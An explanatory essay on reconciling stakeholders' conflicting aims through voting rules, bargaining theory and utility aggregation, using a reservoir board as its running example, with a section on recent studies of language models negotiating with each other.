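# Reconciling the conflicting purposes of several stakeholders: negotiation, voting and governance protocols

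## Several stakeholders, one decision

Groups often have to make a single decision for people who want different things. A city council passes one budget, the heirs to a house either sell it or keep it, and the countries along a river divide the same water. Most of the theory about such decisions comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and social choice theory, which studies how individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, combine into a collective decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces social choice theory to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured different ways of counting votes, and to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave the subject its modern form in 1951.

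A stakeholder is a person or group whom a decision affects and who has a claim to influence it. The options are the outcomes the group must choose among. A mechanism is a rule that turns what the stakeholders say or do into a decision. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this idea formal in 1960. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome. Ballots, offers in a negotiation and refusals to sign are all messages in this sense.

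A joint decision is difficult because it binds everyone, including those who would have chosen something else. The users of one reservoir, for example, cannot each run it their own way.

### The reservoir board

Suppose a nine-member board runs a reservoir and must choose a plan for a dry year. Farmers hold four seats, the town holds three, and a river trust, a charity that looks after the river below the dam, holds two. Plan A supplies the farms first, plan B supplies the town first, and plan C cuts everyone's supply and keeps the river flowing.

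| Group | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 4 | A | C | B |
| Town | 3 | B | C | A |
| River trust | 2 | C | B | A |

Each line of the table gives a ranking, which orders the options from best to worst but doesn't show how far apart they are. A utility is a number for how much a stakeholder values an option, so it also shows strength of preference. A farmer with a good well might score the plans 10 for A, 9 for C and 0 for B. Another farmer, whose orchard will die without the full supply, might score them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the plans A, C, B. People have long disagreed about whether the second farmer's 10 can be compared with a townsman's 10. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives this as his reason for using only rankings.

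The fallback is what each stakeholder gets if the group reaches no agreement. For the board, it might be last year's allocation or a cut imposed by a regulator. People judge a deal against their fallback as much as against their hopes. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes environmentalists who sign up to "responsible development", though it is not their first choice, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise.

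An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. All three plans pass this test, since each is some group's favourite and any move away from it would hurt that group. If the board's engineers found a version of C that lost less water to leaks and gave every group a little more, the old C would no longer be Pareto-efficient. The board can use this test to reject wasteful plans, but not to choose between A, B and C.

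The plan the board chooses depends on the voting method, even when no member's preferences change. If every member votes for a favourite, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. If A and B then go to a second round, the river trust's members move to B, and B wins five to four. If the board instead compares the plans two at a time, C wins, beating A by five to four and B by six to three.

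This happens in real groups too. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) describes scientists who ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two voting methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked a different set, and a plain count of first choices would have picked a third. The political scientist William Riker, who emphasized such cases, held that even an observer who knew every voter's true preferences could not predict the group's choice without also knowing the voting method. Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of plausible conditions, led Riker to conclude that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. This reading has been influential in political science, but as the political theorist Gerry Mackie points out, not all social choice theorists accept that voting results are arbitrary and meaningless.

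The board's case fits a milder conclusion. Each count reflects a fact about the nine members: more of them rank A first than any other plan, a majority prefers B to A, and no majority prefers another plan to C. The rankings don't determine which of these facts should decide the matter. Someone has to choose a rule, and the board has no purpose independent of any rule against which to check that choice.

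### Interests, beliefs and values

People may rank options differently because they want the same scarce thing, expect different consequences, or care about different ends, and the ranking alone does not show which. The town could have ranked the options B, C, A because it needs water, because it expects C to leave the taps dry in August, or because it believes households come before crops.

Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish values, beliefs and policy preferences in a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. They found three camps. Pragmatists cared most about the local community, believed that the road served it, and wanted to keep the road. Preservationists cared most about the forest, believed that the road harmed it, and wanted the road closed. Optimists also put the environment first, but they wanted to keep the road because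 they believed that it could help the environment, for instance by bringing tourism that would raise the region's profile. The Optimists therefore shared a leading value with the Preservationists but agreed with the Pragmatists about policy. A good study showing that tourism harmed the forest might have persuaded the Optimists to support closing the road, but it would have given the Pragmatists much less reason to change their position. People can even agree unanimously on an action for conflicting reasons, as when two men both want a duel because each expects to win it.

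When stakeholders disagree about beliefs, they need better information, and a vote can supply some. Condorcet proved that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question of fact, and the members judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If nine independent members who are each right 60 per cent of the time vote on the August forecast, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. But if all the farmers follow one expert, all the townspeople another and the trust a third, the board has only three independent opinions, and the figure falls to about 65 per cent. If the nine members judge independently but are each right only 40 per cent of the time, they do worse together than alone, and the majority is right about 27 per cent of the time.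 The theorem also applies only to questions of fact, so it cannot settle whether households should come before crops.

Conflicts of interest leave room for trade. The town can pay farmers to leave a field fallow, or the farmers can give up water in the month when they need it least, and bargaining theory has several formulas for dividing what both sides gain. An offer of money may do little for someone who thinks it wrong to let a river run dry. Experiments suggest that disputes over values are harder to settle well. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs of people negotiate over either resources or values. The pairs with a value conflict generally reached lower joint outcomes. Stressing a shared identity did not raise joint outcomes in the value conflicts, but having negotiators affirm the other side reversed the pattern. Schuster, Harinck and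 Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, found that people who negotiated over values thought less well of the negotiation than people who negotiated over utility with the same objective result. In exploratory analyses, they also had less respect for their counterpart as an equal. Putting negotiators in a frame of mind to look for joint solutions counteracted this.

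A dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado illustrates a possible remedy for conflicts over deeply held values. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, 60 to 70 people met monthly and then weekly, including gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. One side insisted that AIDS was a public health issue, and the other that it was a moral one. All of them wanted less suffering and death from the start, but this shared goal did not end the impasse. They made progress only after each side had accepted that it would not convert the other. Their written agreement stated that prevention methods should suit a range of moral perspectives. It included both moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the fundamentalists disliked. Each side kept its own values but conceded that the other's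 could have a place in public policy.

### What to ask of a mechanism

Efficiency is the least controversial requirement for a mechanism. It means that the mechanism should not choose an option when another would be better for some and worse for none. Fairness is harder to define. In 1952 Kenneth May defined part of it precisely for choices between two options. Under his condition of anonymity, the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Under neutrality, the rule favors neither option. A majority vote among the nine members satisfies both conditions, but it can treat seats equally and still treat the people they represent very unequally. Neither condition determines whether farmers should hold four of the nine seats. The farmers may argue that they use the most water, and the town may argue that it has the most people.

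A mechanism also needs true information, and stakeholders can have reasons to misreport their preferences. If the board counts only first choices, the river trust does better by voting for B than for its real favourite, because B then beats A by five to four and the trust prefers B to A. A mechanism is strategyproof when nobody can gain by misreporting preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a dictatorship is trivially strategyproof, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters. If one farmer makes the whole decision, the board gets honest reports and an efficient plan, but no fairness between its members.

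A decision is stable if no group with the power to overturn it prefers another option. Under majority rule, Plan A is unstable because the same five members would rather have B or C, while Plan C is stable. With some sets of rankings, no option is stable, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Losers who cannot overturn a decision can still ignore it, obstruct it or leave. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, call the consent of the losers a key indicator of democratic vitality. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues ran a large number of experiments, some with hypothetical cases and some in the field, to test the theory that people's willingness to accept a decision depends strongly on how fairly authorities make it. They found that whether people got the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on acceptance,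 though they concede that central parts of the theory are true. If that holds for the reservoir, the farmers' reaction to plan B will depend mainly on how much water they lose, and less on how well the chair ran the meeting. This is a practical argument for options like C, which nobody ranks last.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

All of this assumes the board's nine seats are fixed. Without the river trust, the board would have seven members and the farmers would hold four of the seven votes, so A would beat each of the other plans by four to three in a majority vote. C beats both other plans under the same rule when the trust is on the board.

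A board vote cannot settle whether the trust should be a member, because the result depends on who votes. Suppose members vote for whichever membership leads to the plan they prefer. The farmers want the trust excluded because they then get A, and the town wants it included because the town prefers C to A. If only the seven vote, they exclude the trust by four to three. If all nine vote, they keep it by five to four. Each group votes to keep its own membership, and a vote on which group should decide would raise the same question of who gets to vote.

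Every voting rule starts from a list of voters, so a cleverer rule would not help decide who belongs on that list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in Arrow's framework, the problem of combining preferences arises only after someone has fixed the options and the people. Political philosophers call the problem of deciding who may take part the democratic boundary problem. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) describes it as a regress: a democracy needs a rule about who may take part before it can begin, and if another democratic body is to choose that rule, someone must first decide who belongs to that body.

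One popular answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Miller thinks this is too generous. A hiring decision affects the candidates more than anyone, but they don't sit on the selection committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract may have a great deal at stake, but they don't vote on who wins it. He thinks affected people can generally demand only that the deciders give their interests due consideration. A narrower answer gives a vote to those whom the decisions bind, since people who must obey a body need some protection from domination by it. Miller finds this more plausible for governments but sometimes too narrow. A residents' association that plants trees binds nobody, yet the residents should surely have a say. Both principles would represent town households on the reservoir board, since they must obey its limits on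 water use. Only the first would represent a fishing village downstream, which is affected by the board's decisions but doesn't have to obey them.

The village may not get due consideration from negotiators if it has no seat at the table. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 458 participants in which an agreement also affected absent parties. Negotiators reached better joint results with each other than for the absent parties, even though they could have helped them without giving anything up, so selfishness cannot explain the neglect. The gap disappeared when the absent parties stood to gain from the negotiators' success, but it persisted when their interests conflicted, as the village's and the board's do if the board leans towards A. These were structured exercises scored in points, whereas a real board has reputations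 and neighbours to think of. Prompting negotiators to think about how the parties depended on one another reduced the gap, so measures short of giving the village a seat may also help.

The question of who counts also comes up when people share an AI system. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to ask whether such a system is aligned (acts as people intend or value) without asking for whom. Developers, users, regulators and the communities it affects often want different things from it.

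Miller proposes treating membership as one of three connected questions: the constituency (who decides), the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which issues the body may decide). He argues that a mismatch between them can be corrected by changing any of the three. The fishing village could get a seat on the board, or the power to set the river's minimum flow could move from the board to a regional authority in which the village has a voice. Miller would choose between such arrangements by asking which is likely to promote political equality and solidarity among the members. People can disagree about that too, and whoever drafts the board's charter has to take a view on it before the first vote.

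## Negotiation and the fallback

A board can impose a plan on members who are outvoted, but any party to a negotiation can refuse. Each party therefore compares offers with its fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) used this comparison to develop a theory of how much each of two people should expect to get when both could gain by cooperating.

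### Nash's solution

Nash describes a negotiation by its feasible set and its fallback. The feasible set contains every agreement open to the two sides, recorded as a pair of utilities. It includes agreements to toss a coin between two deals, which add utility pairs between those of the deals themselves. The fallback is also a pair of utilities. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any party can bring about the fallback alone, while an agreement needs everyone's consent. Nash also assumes that the two people are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences.

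Suppose the farmers and the town have 12 units of water to divide. If they fail to agree, a regulator gives the farmers 2 units and the town 4, and keeps the other 6 behind the dam. Each side values every unit equally, so the number of units it gets can serve as its utility. Every split that uses all 12 units is Pareto-efficient, and both sides prefer such a split to no deal if it gives the farmers more than 2 but fewer than 8 units.

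Nash's solution is the split that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. If the farmers get x units, they gain x − 2 and the town gains 8 − x. The product is 8 when the farmers get 4 units, 9 when they get 5, and 8 when they get 6. The solution is therefore 5 units for the farmers and 7 for the town, a gain of 3 each.

The product may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four conditions, or axioms:

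- Pareto efficiency: the parties don't leave available gains unused.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: the agreement doesn't change if someone measures a party's utility on a different scale, say from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one remains possible, the parties still choose it.

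Nash proved that only his solution satisfies all four conditions. He first sets the fallback at zero for both sides and rescales their utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a feasible deal with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. The solution for the larger set must be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, it must be the solution there too, by contraction independence.

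At Nash's solution, any small change that raises one side's gain by 1 per cent cuts the other's by at least 1 per cent. Percentages can be compared without a common scale, so there is no need to settle the old dispute about whether a gain of 10 for a farmer equals a gain of 10 for a townsman.

In this theory, each side's share depends heavily on the fallbacks. If the farmers dig wells that raise their fallback from 2 units to 4, only 4 units of surplus remain to share, and the split becomes 6 and 6. The farmers gain one unit from the deal even if they never use the wells. They would gain the same amount by instead lowering the town's fallback from 4 units to 2. Each side therefore has a reason to improve its own fallback, or damage the other's, before the talks begin.

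This is a serious weakness if the board wants Nash's solution as a standard of fairness. Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do from using it to advise an arbitrator on what they should do. The prediction that people with good fallbacks get more seems right. But an arbitrator who used the same rule would pass on any injustice that had produced those fallbacks.

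The outcome also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs uses the example of a country that wants to charge a high tariff during its accession to the European Union, while the Union wants a low one. Nash's solution sets the tariff halfway up the range if both are risk-neutral, but only a third of the way up if the country becomes more risk-averse, because it will concede more to avoid losing the deal. A negotiator can therefore gain by pretending to be less afraid of failure, and an arbitrator who asks the parties for their utilities has to expect this.

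### When one side has less to hope for

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Suppose the fallbacks are 2 and 4 again, but the farmers' canals can carry only 6 units. Nash's solution remains 5 and 7, since that split is still possible. The town might object that the farmers are now only 1 unit short of the most they could get, while the town is 3 short of its maximum of 10.

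Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that addresses this objection. It finds the most each side could gain without pushing the other below its fallback, then gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum gain. With the canal limit, the farmers could gain at most 4 units and the town at most 6. There is enough water to give each side 60 per cent of its maximum, so the farmers gain 2.4 units and the town 3.6, for totals of 4.4 and 7.6.

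| Case | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks of 2 and 4 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 |
| Farmers' fallback rises to 4 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Fallbacks of 2 and 4, farmers can use at most 6 | 5 and 7 | 4.4 and 7.6 |

*The farmers' units come first in each pair.*

The two rules share the other three axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity: if new agreements become possible and the most the other side could gain stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the farmers and the town can gain 0 and 8 points respectively, 6 and 6, or 8 and 0, or any mixture of these. Nash's solution is 6 and 6. Better canals then let the farmers gain 8 while the town gains 5.6. For any given gain to the farmers, the town can now have at least as much as before, but Nash's solution moves to 8 and 5.6, so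 the town ends up with less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side about 6.15.

Each of the two axioms sounds reasonable alone, but no rule can satisfy both along with the other three. Nash defended contraction independence by arguing that two people who think a bargain is fair should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance. This argument is persuasive if the farmers never expected more than 6 units, but less so if people judge a compromise by how far each side falls short of what it hoped for, as the town does here.

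### Offers and counter-offers

Neither rule describes any actual haggling. Nash wanted a theory that did, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation process. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model of this kind in 1982. One of two players proposes how to split a sum. The other accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. They can go on for ever, but each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor d, which lies between 0 and 1.

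*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the solution, which counts only credible threats, meaning those that a player would want to carry out. If each proposer can expect a share s, a player who hears an offer can refuse it, propose next and get s one period later, which is worth ds today. The first proposer has to offer exactly ds and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − ds, which gives s = 1/(1 + d).

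No other outcome is possible. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any equilibrium. A responder accepts anything above dM, so the proposer gets at least 1 − dM. A responder never accepts less than dm, so the proposer gets at most 1 − dm. Therefore M − m is at most d(M − m), and since d is below 1, M and m must be equal.

If d is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent. When offers follow each other quickly, d approaches 1 and the advantage of going first disappears, leaving an equal split. Differences in patience matter more than going first. A first proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets about 71 per cent against someone with 0.8, but only about 36 per cent if the factors are reversed. The direction of this effect is consistent with evidence from real markets. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and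 colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) connected this game to Nash's axioms in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They studied one version in which the players hurry because they are impatient and another in which they hurry because the talks might break down. As the pressure to agree becomes negligible, both results approach Nash's solution. For example, an equal split of the 6 surplus units gives the farmers 5 and the town 7.

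The link holds only if the analyst uses the right payoffs as the fallback. Suppose the farmers and the town receive nothing while they argue, but either can leave for good after refusing an offer, the farmers with 2 units and the town with 4. With rapid offers, they settle on 6 units each, because neither can credibly threaten to leave when it would do better by continuing to bargain. If the town could get 7 units by leaving, it would get exactly 7 in the agreement. In this model, an outside offer affects the result only if it is better than what its owner would have got by bargaining without it. To use Nash's formula, a negotiator therefore has to find out what each side receives during a dispute, as well as what it could get by leaving.

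Rubinstein's precise prediction also depends on other assumptions. If delay costs each player a fixed amount per period instead of a proportion, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything. If two players must divide a dollar into whole cents and are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium. People also care about more than their own payoff. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The data fitted a model in which players adjusted to their experience and had a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

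### Trading across issues

If the parties have only one thing to divide and waste none of it, one side can gain only at the other's expense. With several issues to negotiate, they can all do better if each concedes on the issues it cares about least.

Suppose the reservoir has 6 units to release in June and 6 in August. A June unit is worth 3 points to the farmers, who have seedlings to water, and an August unit is worth 1. For the town, which fills with visitors in August, the values are reversed. If the two sides settle each month separately and split the water evenly, each gets 3 units in June and 3 in August, worth 12 points. If the farmers take all of June and the town takes all of August, each still gets 6 units, but they are worth 18 points.

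Nash's paper contains a similar example, in which Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. Bill hands over the ball, even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has no money and needs some way to compensate Jack. If the two could pay each other, and the numbers were sums of money, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

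To find such trades, negotiators have to learn which issues matter most to each other, but revealing this can be risky. A farmer who admits that August water is nearly worthless to him invites the town to demand it for nothing. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), cited by Bergemann and colleagues, showed that negotiators routinely overlook such trades, even in cooperative settings.

### Three parties and a majority

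The theory so far covers two parties, each of which can refuse a deal. The reservoir board has three groups, and any two of them have a majority: the farmers and the town together have seven votes, the farmers and the river trust six, and the town and the trust five. If each group votes as a bloc and a majority can approve any division of 12 units, no division is stable.

Suppose the farmers and the town agree to take 6 units each and leave none for the river. The trust can offer the farmers 7 units and keep 5 for the river, which both prefer. The town, now left with nothing, can offer the trust 6 and keep 6. The farmers can then make the town a better offer, and so on. Any division can be overturned this way, because at least one group must be getting some water, and the other two can take it and share it.

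Plan C was stable when the board had only three plans to choose from, but no plan is stable once the groups can design new ones to attract a partner. Better negotiating skills can't change this, since every agreement leaves two groups that could do better. If all three groups had to consent, none could lose its share in this way, but any of them could block a deal. Real majorities do settle on divisions, and the rules about who may propose and when the voting stops strongly influence which ones.

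### Private values

Nash and Rubinstein assume that the parties know each other's preferences. In practice, a seller rarely knows the most that a buyer would pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this ignorance unavoidably reduces efficiency. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, each could fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Full efficiency means that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

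No mechanism can achieve this while meeting three modest conditions: honest reporting is each side's best response to honesty from the other, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. The result covers every form of haggling as well as formal procedures, because an honest mediator could ask both sides for their values and reproduce whatever their haggling would have led to.

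The reason is that getting both sides to report their values honestly can require a subsidy. Suppose a farmer might sell a unit of water to the town, and each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A mediator could make both of them honest by charging the town the farmer's reported value and paying the farmer the town's reported value. Neither could then improve the price by lying. If the farmer values the unit at $50 and the town at $70, the town pays $50 and the farmer receives $70. Each gains the full $20 that the trade creates, and the mediator has to cover the $20 difference between the payments. The mediator's average loss equals the whole average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme could achieve the same result with a smaller average loss.

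Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this example completes a sale only when the town's value exceeds the farmer's by at least $25. A simple procedure can achieve this. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the town's is higher, they trade at the average. Each side shades its price in its own favor. In the equilibrium, the farmer with a value of $50 asks for about $58 and the town with a value of $70 offers $55, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have created $20 of value.

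On a scale where the values run from 0 to 1, the average gain is 1/6 if every worthwhile trade takes place. If only those where the values differ by at least 1/4 take place, the average gain falls to 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the maximum. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades then fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. A profit-seeking broker who controlled the market would allow a trade only when the values differed by at least 1/2, which would realize half of the possible gains.

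The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. They found that efficient trade is possible if people's utilities don't respond too strongly to their private information. Trading several things at once can also help. In the original theorem, the seller who values the object most is the hardest to persuade to take part. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, shows that when a seller owns assets that can partly replace one another, the hardest owner to persuade may place a middling or even low value on one of them. This makes it cheaper to get sellers to take part.

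In an experiment by Davis and Hyndman (2021), people who bargained with private information usually reached agreement with little delay. According to the summary in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), Davis and Hyndman credited experience, institutional norms and communication. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which leaves room for most of the gains to survive and doesn't cover people who would rather be honest than shade their price.

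### Language models as negotiators

Some companies now let language models negotiate for them. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses such agents for smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. Several studies in 2026 had models bargain with each other in experiments where the researchers knew both sides' true values and could measure how much of the possible gain the models missed.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built AgenticPay, a test with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. Buyer and seller agents exchanged messages and proposed contracts that covered price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. Neither agent could see the other's priorities. Changing the price only moved value between them, so they could create value only through the other terms, as the farmers and the town did with June and August.

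The five models reached deals easily. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, and the average negotiation took fewer than seven rounds. But the deals captured only 57 to 67 per cent of the available value. Liu and colleagues also counted the deals that were both nearly efficient and reasonably fair, which made up at most 8.9 per cent of any model's agreements. Their standard of fairness was generous, since an efficient deal that split the gains 72 to 28 would have passed. Some of the value may have been lost through a poor choice of partner, because many tasks had several buyers or sellers and the maximum was based on the best possible match.

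Liang and Xu found much higher efficiency in a supply chain. A seller who could make a product for 30 a unit bargained with a buyer who could resell it for 60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, which describes how fully rational players would bargain if they drew correct conclusions from each other's offers.

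In the main set of negotiations, the models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the per-round penalty for delay stated in the instructions, the models kept only 66 per cent of the surplus, compared with 96 per cent in the equilibrium. This gap is less important in practice because a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the delay penalty as a stress test.

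Weaker models made many more mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group in none. The split of the surplus depended instead on the discount factors in the instructions and on who made the model. The discount factors explained 90 per cent of the variation that the design produced, which fits Rubinstein's emphasis on patience. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. A farmer and a townsman using equally capable models could therefore get quite different results for reasons unrelated to their water.

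The two studies probably differ in efficiency because both sides in the supply chain had the payoff formulas and could calculate a good quantity, while the models in AgenticPay had to discover each other's priorities and then make trades based on them.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, separated these two steps. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 trials of each condition. They also read the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents usually identified early and correctly what the other side wanted.

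The summary did little to help the side that had it. When only the seller had it, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better for the buyer than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. Chance could explain the seller's loss, but there is no sign of the gain a shrewd bargainer would have made. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

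Opening offers also mattered in the study by Bergemann and colleagues, where five models conducted 15,000 negotiations over price alone. The most successful model opened far above its cost when selling and then conceded gradually. It got the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. The models in all four studies date from early 2026 or before, and the supply-chain results suggest that newer ones will make fewer plain errors. It is harder to predict whether they will also be better at finding trades, since even the strongest model in AgenticPay left a third of the value unclaimed.

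Cosentino and colleagues tried to teach their agents to trade by making them name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this raised the rate of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the deals more efficient. Simply giving both sides summaries of each other's priorities worked better, cutting the average distance from an efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053, though more negotiations failed than when neither side had a summary.

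## Adding up stakeholders' gains in one objective

Negotiators miss trades partly because neither side knows what the other cares about most. A planner who knew everyone's utilities could combine them in one formula and choose the option with the highest score. The planner might be an arbitrator, a government agency or a shared computer system. The stakeholders would then have to agree on a formula instead of an outcome.

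### Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest formula adds up the utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding that starts from premises about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
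- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of the planner's own.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the planner. If someone also finds it strictly better, so does the planner. This is the Pareto principle.

Harsanyi concluded that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The Pareto principle makes the planner indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, so the planner's utility can depend only on the people's expected utilities. A planner who follows expected utility also values a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and only a weighted sum behaves this way for every pair of outcomes. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers supplied sound proofs.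 *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who departs only slightly from the Pareto principle must still use something close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's premises are open to dispute. Suppose a coin toss gives the farmers 8 and the town nothing, or the reverse. Each side expects 4, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 4. The Pareto principle for lotteries then requires Harsanyi's planner to be indifferent too, although the toss is sure to leave one side with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this principle. The economist Peter Diamond objected instead to the planner's use of expected utility. If only one side can have the water, a planner who adds utilities sees no difference between tossing a coin for it and giving it to the farmers, but many people would think the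 toss fairer.

### Whose units?

The theorem says nothing about what the weights should be, and this matters because a utility scale has no natural unit. If the farmers score plan A at 10, C at 4 and B at 0, they are indifferent between C and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B. Scores of 100, 40 and 0 describe exactly the same preferences. Suppose the board adds one set of scores for each group:

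| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Town | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| River trust | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Sum with the farmers' scores multiplied by 10 | 100 | 15 | 55 |

Plan C wins on the first scale and plan A on the second. Any multiplier above 2.5 changes the winner. Nash's product of gains doesn't have this problem, because rescaling one side's utilities multiplies every option's product by the same number.

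One remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, a rule that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls relative utilitarianism. But this gives a farmer whose orchard will die no more weight than a neighbour with a good well. It also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes plan D, worth 0 to the farmers and −20 to both the town and the trust. Rescaling now squeezes the town's and the trust's other scores into the top third of the scale, and A beats C by 2.33 to 2.23.

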